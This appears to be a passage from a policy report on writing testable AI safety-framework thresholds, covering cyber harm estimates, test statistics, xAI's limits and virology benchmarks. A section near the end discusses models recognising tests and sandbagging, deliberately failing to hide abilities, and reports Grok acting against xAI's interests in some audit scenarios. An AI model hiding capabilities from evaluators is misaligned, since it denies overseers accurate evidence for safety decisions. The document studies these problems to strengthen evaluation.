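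Murray and colleagues run their calculation many times on a computer, each time multiplying values drawn from the experts' ranges rather than only their best guesses. The result is an estimate of the chance that damage in a year will exceed a given amount. The ranges cover uncertainty about the average, but not how bad an exceptional year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates total damage where a few extreme events cause most of it, and they would model those events separately. This is a serious gap for safety frameworks, which exist mainly because of extreme events.

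### A worked example in cyber offence

Anterola and colleagues used this approach in July 2026 to compare developers' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI describes what a model can do. Calculating expected harm is one way to put both on the same scale. The comparison starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about USD 500 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues divided among ten types of attack. The type with the most attempts is phishing for passwords, with 80 million attempts × 0.10 × USD 10,000 = USD 80 billion.

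They then estimated the added harm if anyone could pay to use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. For phishing, they assumed 20% more attempts and a 0.12 chance that each new attempt would succeed. The added harm would be 16 million new attempts × 0.12 × USD 10,000 per success, or USD 19.2 billion.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success (USD) | Baseline harm (USD billion) | Added by AI (USD billion) |
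|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 0.10 | 10,000 | 80 | 19.20 |
| Common malware | 20 million | 0.10 | 20,000 | 40 | 7.20 |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 0.17 | 250,000 | 85 | 15.00 |
| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 0.20 | 550,000 | 55 | 8.25 |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 0.50 | 4 million | 100 | 12.00 |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 0.50 | 4 million | 50 | 6.00 |
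| Unknown flaws in hardened targets | 2,500 | 0.20 | 50 million | 25 | 0.06 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 700 | 0.10 | 500 million | 35 | 0.18 |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 0.10 | 3 billion | 18 | 0.01 |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 0.10 | 10 billion | 12 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 500 | 67.90 |

The added harm also depends on the release condition, the way the developer makes the model available. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure figure, which is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the weights and remove the safeguards. For trusted access, where the developer checks who its customers are, the figure depends on the attacker. It is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who seldom pass identity checks, and 0.09 for a state, which can pose as a legitimate customer.

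| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm (USD billion a year) | Range if baseline is USD 100 billion to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 |
| Public access | 1 | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

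They set the limit at USD 1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, SB 53. Dividing 1 by 67.9 gives 0.0147, so a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A drafter could turn this into a rule that a model above a certain level of ability may go to customers only if auditors find that exposure is below a stated share of that level. The auditors would measure how often false identities get through, how often users defeat the model's refusals, how often thieves take over accounts, and how well the developer protects the weights. At least one company already considers release conditions, though less numerically. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's risk levels depend on whether it plans a closed, limited or open-weights release.

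### How far the example holds up

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would come to USD 500 billion, so the large share from phishing and fraud is an assumption rather than a finding. The exposure figures have no source either. The estimate for trusted access is about a third of the limit, so if exposure is a little over three times what they assumed, trusted access would exceed the limit too.

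The USD 500 billion estimate comes from research that gives a 90% interval of USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion, and every dollar figure in the example scales with this estimate. A developer could allow about 7% of public exposure at the low end of the interval and about 0.7% at the high end, so the example's "about 1.5%" falls within a tenfold range.

Another problem is that two estimates of the chance that an attack on a large firm succeeds differ sevenfold. Anterola and colleagues use 0.60, because Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network, but the chain of stages gives 0.084. They leave the difference as an open question. Using the lower figure reduces the total only to about USD 52 billion, since most of the added harm comes from phishing, malware and fraud.

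They also set the benefits to defenders at zero, although a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them. As a check, they suppose that AI defences cancel all the added harm from the four cheapest types of attack, which leaves about USD 18 billion. But this check is too narrow, because defenders could also use the model against attacks that would have happened anyway. A 14% cut in the existing USD 500 billion of harm would outweigh the USD 67.9 billion of added harm. The calculation can therefore support a claim about how much attackers gain, but not about whether the world would be worse off.

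The limit also doesn't match the estimate. Anterola and colleagues explain that SB 53's billion dollars refers to damage from a single incident, while their total adds up a year of incidents, most of them small. Only two types of attack, those on critical infrastructure and those at national scale, cause more than a billion dollars in damage on average, and by their inputs AI would add a successful one about once every 380 years. It would add a successful supply-chain attack about once every three years, with average damage of USD 500 million, though some of those might exceed a billion. These figures would worry someone who feared a single catastrophe much less than someone who feared a general increase in crime. Drafters have to decide which of the two they want to prevent before they choose a number.

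Anterola and colleagues' calculation can't show at what level of ability the danger begins, because every model they consider is far above the limit. They calculate that, under public access, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about USD 49.9 billion of harm a year, and one that completes it 2 times in 10 would add USD 55.9 billion. The figure for weaker models stays high partly because the estimates for phishing and fraud are the same for every model. Counting only attacks on large firms would give a usable capability threshold. On their inputs, the added harm from those attacks reaches USD 1 billion when the model succeeds about 3% of the time, or between about 2% and 17% over the whole range for the baseline.

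Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on whether a model completes the simulated attack at all, which no model had done before 2026. They say this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures were revised, and it is probably their most secure conclusion. Release conditions would also still matter, because their importance depends on who can reach the model, not on the size of the baseline.

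The claim that public access would add more than USD 1 billion of harm, before counting benefits to defenders, is fairly secure. It holds across the whole range for the baseline, with the lower chance of success, and with the cheap attacks removed entirely, provided only one of these changes at a time. Changing all three together lowers the figure to about USD 0.6 billion. The 1.5% target and the approval of trusted access are much less secure, and both need better data before anyone writes them into a criterion.

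### Whether the numbers are worth having

One objection is that this arithmetic makes guesswork look like measurement. Companies have an interest in low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that they could use the uncertainty to get the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". The methods also come from industries where engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, this is not the case for general-purpose AI. The paper also reports no consensus on which current methods are best, even though the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to use the best ones.

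The reply is that a company that releases a model has accepted some increase in the risk of an attack, whether or not anyone there has estimated it. Koessler and colleagues argue the same of the value judgements, which companies already make implicitly whenever they decide to deploy. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to prove wrong. If analysts instead predict ten times the damage and the yearly figures don't change, they know they have to revise their analysis.

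The reply is right about the hidden assumptions but less convincing about learning from mistakes, at least in the cyber example. An extra USD 67.9 billion is only 14% of a baseline that might be anywhere between USD 100 billion and USD 1 trillion, so analysts couldn't detect it in the global total. They would need narrower records that use the same method every year, such as insurance claims for ransomware, and would still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

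Drafters can reduce the false precision without giving up the numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Jackson and colleagues describe, estimate risk in broad bands and record the assumptions behind each one. A band of tens of billions of dollars would have fairly described the added harm from public access. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different stages, so that no one person can manipulate the total. In biology, Anterola and colleagues gave no total because they judged the evidence too thin.

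Other industries don't share a single limit on acceptable risk that a drafting group could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose the figure for AI. Until a regulator does, a drafting group that uses this method has to choose its own figure and should say that it has done so.

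## Making the criterion testable

After choosing a threshold, a drafting group must word it so that a test can show whether a model has crossed it. Companies have mostly not done this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on how well they define the risk they will accept, because their thresholds often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

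A criterion is testable if it meets five conditions, which a drafter can check before anyone runs the test:

- The group fixes the result that triggers action before testing starts.
- The text specifies the version of the model, the harness (the software, tools, prompts and limits within which testers run the model), the computing budget, and the elicitation.
- A second competent team following the same text would reach the same verdict.
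- Either verdict is possible for the models the group expects to test.
- The result tracks the harm that the group fears.

If the trigger isn't fixed in advance, a company can look at a score and then decide it is low enough. Small changes to the test set-up can also reverse a verdict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, normally allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of narrow hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under that limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. A criterion requiring success on all six could have produced either verdict on the same model, depending on the limit.

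The same suite shows why either verdict has to be possible. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. The suite is then saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

The conditions about a second team and about harm correspond to two older ideas, reliability and construct validity. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applied both to Anthropic's first safety framework. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across evaluators and contexts. A test can be reliable and still have little construct validity. Ten teams might get the same score for a model on a multiple-choice virology exam, but that score might poorly predict whether the model could help a beginner in a laboratory. It is harder for a test to have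 construct validity without reliability, because a result that changes from one team to the next can't track anything very well.

### Rewriting a vague threshold

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, the one below Critical, is a useful example. In the April 2025 wording, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model can reach this level by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". (It can also reach it by automating the discovery and use of software flaws, which would need a separate test.) Two engineers who watched the same model could disagree about whether an attack that starts from a stolen password is end-to-end, whether one success in twenty counts as automating, or which defences make a target reasonably hardened.

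The drafters can begin by replacing the description with a task, such as taking over a simulated company network without human help. They then have to decide where the attack starts and list the network's defences. People can still argue about whether these are the right defences, but the list makes clear which ones the network had.

Next, they specify the set-up. The developer should submit its strongest version of the model, because a weaker one could pass while the strongest is already in use. The testers should switch off refusals, since the threshold concerns what the model can do. A common harness makes results comparable between companies, but a developer may have a better one, so the higher of the two results should count. The text might then read:

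> An independent team gives the strongest available version of the model, without refusals, *n* attempts to take over the group's test network. The network has up-to-date software, tools that detect intruders, and a response system that cuts off any they detect. Each attempt starts from one employee's computer that the attacker already controls, and the model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The team runs all *n* attempts with the group's harness and again with the developer's. High-level safeguards apply if the model takes over the network in *k* or more attempts with either harness.

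Before adopting this criterion, the drafters should test a few existing models on the network. If all of them take it over, or none gets past the first few steps, it is probably the wrong network. The drafters should also ask people who investigate real break-ins whether the network resembles those that criminals attack, since the wording alone can't establish construct validity. They still have to choose *n* and *k*, and choosing them badly can undo much of this work.

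### xAI's numerical limits

A criterion needs more than a number to be testable, as two limits that xAI adopted in August 2025 show. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a limit of 1 in 20 on the restricted questions in its SecureBio benchmark and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure.

The framework doesn't specify whether testers should also try jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on the restricted questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that a user who finds one jailbreak that works on everything can use it every time, so a low average on a fixed list offers little protection.

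A limit on answers to questions also misses harmful work that a model does with tools. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that the model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a chat test, and with only about 1% when users added jailbreaks. But on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, it complied 30% of the time. The two tests use different requests, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the tools. The card gives no result for the SecureBio benchmark, so outsiders can't check whether the model met the limit.

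MASK compares two answers from the same model. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers separately ask the model the same question in a neutral setting to find out what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure, so evasions and refusals don't count as lies. According to the AI Lab Watch post, Grok 2 lied on 63% of questions, was honest on 14%, and did something else, such as evading, on the other 23%. A model that lied on 49% of questions could therefore meet xAI's limit even if it was seldom honest.

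The larger problem is that xAI used its MASK limit as the criterion for loss of control, where the worry is that a model pursues its own aims against its developer's wishes. A model that lies about a mammoth to please its employer is too obedient, which is a different fault. A model with hidden aims might score very well, because it would have a reason to appear honest. The limit therefore had very low construct validity, even though anyone can understand the number.

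The limit also did not work consistently across set-ups. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in the company's model catalogue, gives that model a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.63 without it, so the model passes only with reasoning. Grok 4.20 has a mode in which several copies of the model work together. xAI released this mode but reported no MASK result for it, because the benchmark's instructions interfere with those given to each copy.

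xAI didn't consistently apply the limit either. Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The company explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". This may be a reasonable view of the model, but the framework had no exception for coding models, and the card doesn't mention the limit.

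xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still included both limits at the end of December, but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, omits them. It refers instead to risk tiers without giving their contents, and bases the final decision partly on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. Dropping the MASK limit weakens protection against loss of control only slightly, but outsiders can no longer show that xAI has missed a published numerical limit, as they could with Grok Code Fast 1.

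### The Last Ones

AISI has a test that is much closer to the harm it is meant to measure. The Last Ones, the simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues used in their cyber estimates, has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack.

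The table combines AISI's results with those that Anterola and colleagues collected. Its last column gives the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a range for the true success rate from a small number of successes. The interval excludes a rate if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5%, or the chance of a count at least as low is below 2.5%.

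| Model | Released | Completed attacks | Average steps (of 32) | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 0 of 10 | 1.7 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 11 | 0 to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | about 11 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, earlier figure | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 22 | 3 to 56% |
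| GPT-5.5, AISI's later figure | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given | 26 to 88% |

AISI attributes the change for Mythos Preview to a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in training. The newer version did better on AISI's cyber tests generally. The gap on this one test could still be luck, since two equally able models with a true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

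For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues took 2 of 10 from OpenAI's system card, while AISI later posted a figure of 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. AISI might have run ten new attempts, tested another version, or graded one attempt differently. If the two sets of attempts were separate, chance would be enough to explain the difference, since a model with a true rate of 25% would produce different counts in two sets of ten about four times out of five. The disagreement therefore isn't evidence that either figure is wrong, but a criterion should require testers to publish the version, the date and every attempt so that readers can trace such differences.

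The zeros for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are also weaker evidence than they look, because according to AISI only 5 of each model's attempts had the full 100 million tokens and the others stopped at 10 million. Five failures at the full budget are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. A rate that high is hard to believe given the average of 11 steps, so here partial progress is better evidence than the count of completed attacks.

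The Last Ones is a limited measure of harm because its simulated network is small and weakly defended. No staff or software try to stop the intruder, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds can attack networks like this one, but it may not be able to defeat "reasonably hardened" targets, so the test can't establish whether a model has reached OpenAI's High level in that way. AISI plans simulations with active defences.

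### The number of attempts

Anterola and colleagues propose that safeguards start when the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval calculated from these counts is above zero, after a preset number of attempts with a fixed harness and budget. They chose zero partly because any other figure, such as 5%, would need defending. They also argue that using the lower end of the interval keeps the verdict from depending on a single lucky attempt. A later section discusses whether this test should set a common floor for all developers.

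The rule does not have that effect. The lower end is the success rate at which the observed number of successes, or more, would have a chance of exactly 2.5%. For one success in *n* attempts, it is the value of *p* that solves

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

If *p* were zero, the left side would also be zero, so the solution must be above zero. It is 0.25% for one success in 10 attempts and 0.05% for one in 50. A single success therefore triggers the rule however many attempts the testers run, and the interval adds nothing to checking whether the model ever succeeded.

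The verdict therefore depends heavily on how many times the testers try. A model with a true success rate *p* triggers the safeguards with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

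A model with a true rate of 2% would probably avoid the safeguards in a test of 10 attempts, but probably not in a test of 50. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts beforehand, but they don't propose a value. If each company chose its own number, those that tested least would have the best chance of avoiding the safeguards.

There is still a good argument for acting on one success. Nobody completes a 32-step attack by luck, the way someone might guess an exam answer. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and one with 50 attempts would have the same 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help less against a defended network, where a failure may alert the defenders and end the attack.

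Requiring more than one success also has drawbacks. If safeguards started only when the lower end of the interval was above 5%, it would take three successes in 10 attempts to trigger them. GPT-5.5 would trigger them on the later figure but not the earlier one, although the two figures are statistically almost indistinguishable. A model with a true success rate of 20% would also fail to trigger them about two times in three. Under the zero rule, the result for GPT-5.5 is at least the same on both figures.

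### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

A successful attack shows that a model has an ability, provided that nobody helped and the model didn't exploit a fault in the test. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because models can fail for many unrelated reasons. Mythos Preview at first could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems. A newer version of the model later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

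Even if the test has no such obstacle, a few failures rule out very little. A count of 0 of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 31%, which is roughly what the first version of Mythos Preview achieved. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as below 5%. This may well be true, given how few steps the models completed, but the counts don't establish it. To rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence, using a one-sided test because only the upper limit matters, the testers need enough failures in a row that

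0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 59. One success among the 59 would break the run.

Drafters can use this to fill in the blanks in the rewritten threshold. If they will tolerate a success rate below 5%, they can set *n* at 59 and *k* at 1. Passing the test then shows, in effect, that a model's rate is below 5%. The test would produce some false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 1% would trigger the safeguards about 45% of the time. With one harness, it could also use up to 5.9 billion tokens, almost six times as many as ten attempts.

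These rules differ mainly in whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. Under the rule Anterola and colleagues propose, a developer benefits from running few attempts. If the criterion instead requires the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, ten failures aren't enough to pass, and a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to pay for more testing. This second rule suits a test of dangerous abilities better, because the developer is the one that can afford the attempts. It also fits Kasirzadeh's proposal that, for the most dangerous levels, developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it.

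A rate ruled out in testing may still occur in real use, because users may have better harnesses or larger budgets than the testers, and developers keep improving a model after its first evaluation. Anterola and colleagues note that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on The Last Ones by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A safety margin allows for such gains by starting safeguards before the model reaches the level the group fears. In its 2026 framework, xAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no size for them, so the promise is impossible to check.

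A group that feared a success rate of 5% could add a margin by requiring testers to rule out 1%, but this would take 299 failures in a row. Measuring partial progress can provide a margin with fewer test runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones without finishing once, and about two months after its release Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. Requiring safeguards at an average of 16 steps would have given about two months' warning. This is only one case, and the next model might progress faster, so a group would have to revisit the margin as results came in.

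### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. Such a model could fail on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or it could behave better than it would with real users. This does little to weaken the evidence from a success, because a model that takes over a network plainly has the ability to do so. It mainly weakens the evidence from failures, and more attempts don't solve the problem, since a model that holds back once may do so every time.

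As a hypothetical example, suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can complete an attack in 5% of attempts, and a 50% chance that it can't complete one at all. After 59 failed attempts, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a model with the ability would recognise the test and deliberately fail every attempt. After the same 59 failures, the chance that the model has the ability would be about 13%, and further failures could never bring it below 9%.

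Measuring how often models recognise tests is difficult. In xAI's automated tests of harmful tendencies, Grok 4.20 remarked on being tested at a rate of 9%, close to the 10% for Grok 4, but the company cautioned that this "does not rule out unverbalized awareness". In one part of the same audit, Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4% of scenarios, compared with 12% for Grok 4. The improvement may be real, but Grok 4.20 remarked on being tested more often than it acted against xAI's interests, so even a modest amount of silent recognition could account for much of the difference.

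MASK is especially exposed to this. A model that is told it is a marketing assistant at a zoo and then asked about mammoths has good reason to suspect a test. More realistic scenarios help, and xAI has revised its scenarios for this reason. A drafting group can also require testers to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and to compare its behaviour in the test with records of real use. The group could also treat a pass as inconclusive if the model makes such remarks in more than a stated share of attempts, though this would give developers a reason to train models not to make them.

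## Building a test that several developers can use

A criterion that applies to several developers needs a test that all of them can run. Companies often use internal tests instead, and Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside experts can write a shared test, but they need companies' help to try it on unreleased models, and they have to keep it informative after several companies start using it.

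### How experts built the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well models troubleshoot practical problems in virology laboratories. It is one of the three most common publicly described biology benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* attributes the test to SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and UFABC, a Brazilian university.

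SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test that began with more than 500 questions, which 68 virologists wrote from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. The team then removed any question that non-experts could answer using web search. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

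To measure a human baseline, the team gave virologists questions matched to their stated areas of greatest expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. This low average may partly reflect the strict scoring. In the current version, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. If each question had six statements, someone who judged each one independently and got 78% of the statements right would answer about 22.5% of the questions correctly. Getting 90% of the statements right would raise that to 53%. The gap between experts and the best models, which now score above 50%, may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

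| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own fields | Original, 322 questions | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Original | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | Original | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release (June 2026) | Original | about 54% |
| Virologists | Revised, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% |
| Beam, an open-weight model | Revised, text-only | 52.0% |
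| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | Revised, text-only | 56.4% |

The last three figures come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the July 2026 version of VCT. They don't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the questions are different. The revised test has 279 questions, and the open-weight models were tested only on those without images. A criterion that uses a VCT score as its threshold should also name the version and the subset of questions.

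When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model scored higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Each official answer is the agreed view of a few virologists, so the expert baseline partly measures how often an individual expert agrees with a small group of others. SecureBio noticed that several models consistently disagreed with the official answer on some questions. The models might share a misconception, or the answer might be wrong, and it is hard to settle which when the models outscore the experts who would normally decide.

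VCT also has limited construct validity as a measure of danger. The questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day, and SecureBio says the test does not measure hazardousness as such. The talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* adds that VCT only covers conversations with a single question and answer. Someone in a laboratory would ask follow-up questions and might misunderstand the first answer.

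### Running the test on the same terms

A shared test needs an owner who maintains it and controls who sees the questions. SecureBio does this for VCT. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that it licenses its tests to several frontier developers, has a contract with CAISI, and receives philanthropic grants. SecureBio is also part of a consortium that will integrate VCT into the European Commission's assessment framework. Having several sources of income makes it less dependent on any one developer. But if companies and regulators all use the same test, an error in its answer key will affect all of their decisions.

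SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which they use to filter training data. This probably makes models safer, but it makes a low score harder to interpret. If the lists resemble the test, filtering could lower a model's score more than it lowers the model's wider knowledge of virology. A second test by different authors would help check this.

Keeping a test's questions off the public internet prevents a model from picking them up there by accident, but a developer that holds a copy could still train on them. Anthropic described VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Nothing suggests that any developer has trained on VCT. Withholding the questions from developers, as Hassabis proposes for his standards body, would prevent such training.

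Even honest developers can get different scores on the same test because they run it differently. For virology questions, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to write itself several hints before answering. Reflection AI gave each question without examples or tools and ran the test three times on 13 models. Both choices are reasonable, but readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of a difference between two models comes from the prompts.

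Answer formatting can also affect scores. In Reflection AI's testing software, the requested answer format was "ANSWER: $LETTERS", and some models copied the dollar sign, which caused the software to treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the dollar sign from every model's answers before grading. Another developer might miss the problem and report a lower score for the same model.

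Refusals are harder to deal with. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related test from SecureBio, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio also calculates scores on only the questions that a model answered, but those questions differ between models and may be easier or harder than average. Reflection AI instead counts any response without the right answer as wrong, which can give a capable model a low score because it refuses often. The best solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but only the developer can provide one.

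### What outside testers need from companies

SecureBio's work on OpenAI's models shows the kind of access that outside testers need. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, with the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions switched off. The models themselves still refused some tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the results on those tasks.

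Testers had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol two months later. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a second version of the model without filters or trained refusals, which SecureBio calls "railfree". On one task, the version intended for release refused, while the railfree version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. A tester with only the release version would have learned that the safeguards worked on that task, but not how capable the model was without them. Testers need to know both, because someone might get around the safeguards or steal the weights.

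Outside testers also need control over their methods and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and published a full report. The report includes a safeguards test from after the model's limited release, in which the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

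Companies publish little about what they ask of testers in return. They can reasonably require testers to keep results confidential until release, store the model securely, and let the company check a report for trade secrets and hazardous details, but that check needs a limit. In METR's pilot assessment of risks inside four companies, readers could at least learn whether redactions had affected the conclusions. A shared testing agreement could require the same disclosure and set a deadline after which the tester may publish even if the company hasn't replied.

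Testers also have to trust the company about which model they are testing. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one that OpenAI "stated to be the representative launch candidate". There is no reason to doubt this, but a model can change between testing and release, so the developer should also have to confirm whether it released the version that was tested.

### What three kinds of test cost and prove

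VCT is a question set, the cheapest kind of test to repeat. Drafters can also use agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to complete a job, or human trials, which measure uplift. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that automated tests are relatively quick but give an incomplete picture, while human trials take longer and provide stronger evidence about real risk.

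| Kind of test | Cost of testing another model | What a strong result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low, once experts have written the questions | The model knows the answers | Whether a person could make use of them |
| Agent task | Moderate, for computing power, a secure test environment and staff to review the attempts | The model can do the task itself | Whether it could do so against a real, defended target |
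| Human trial | High, for participants, supervision and often a laboratory | People do better with the model | Whether other users or newer models would do better still |

### Agent tasks from academic benchmarks

Two of the agent benchmarks that companies have adopted came from universities. Researchers at Stanford built one of them, Cybench, in 2024 from 40 tasks used in four hacking competitions. In each task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a program or website to find a hidden piece of text. Grading is simple because the model either finds the text or doesn't. The researchers also didn't need to collect a human baseline, because the competition organisers had recorded the fastest team's time on each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

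Competition tasks are puzzles designed to be solvable. CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025, instead uses 1,507 flaws that people had found and repaired in 188 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grading software runs this input on the unrepaired and repaired code, and the model succeeds if the unrepaired code fails and the repaired code does not.

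CyberGym is closer to real hacking than Cybench because its flaws are real. But the model gets a description of what to look for, which an attacker searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. Unlike The Last Ones, neither benchmark requires the model to get through a whole network. A high score on CyberGym is therefore good evidence that a model can exploit a flaw once someone has described it, but weaker evidence that it can carry out an attack from start to finish.

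### Human trials

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of how much language models help beginners in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have both language models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

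The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The available models included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on VCT questions in their own fields. A model can therefore do much better than experts on a question set without making an obvious difference to what beginners achieve in a laboratory.

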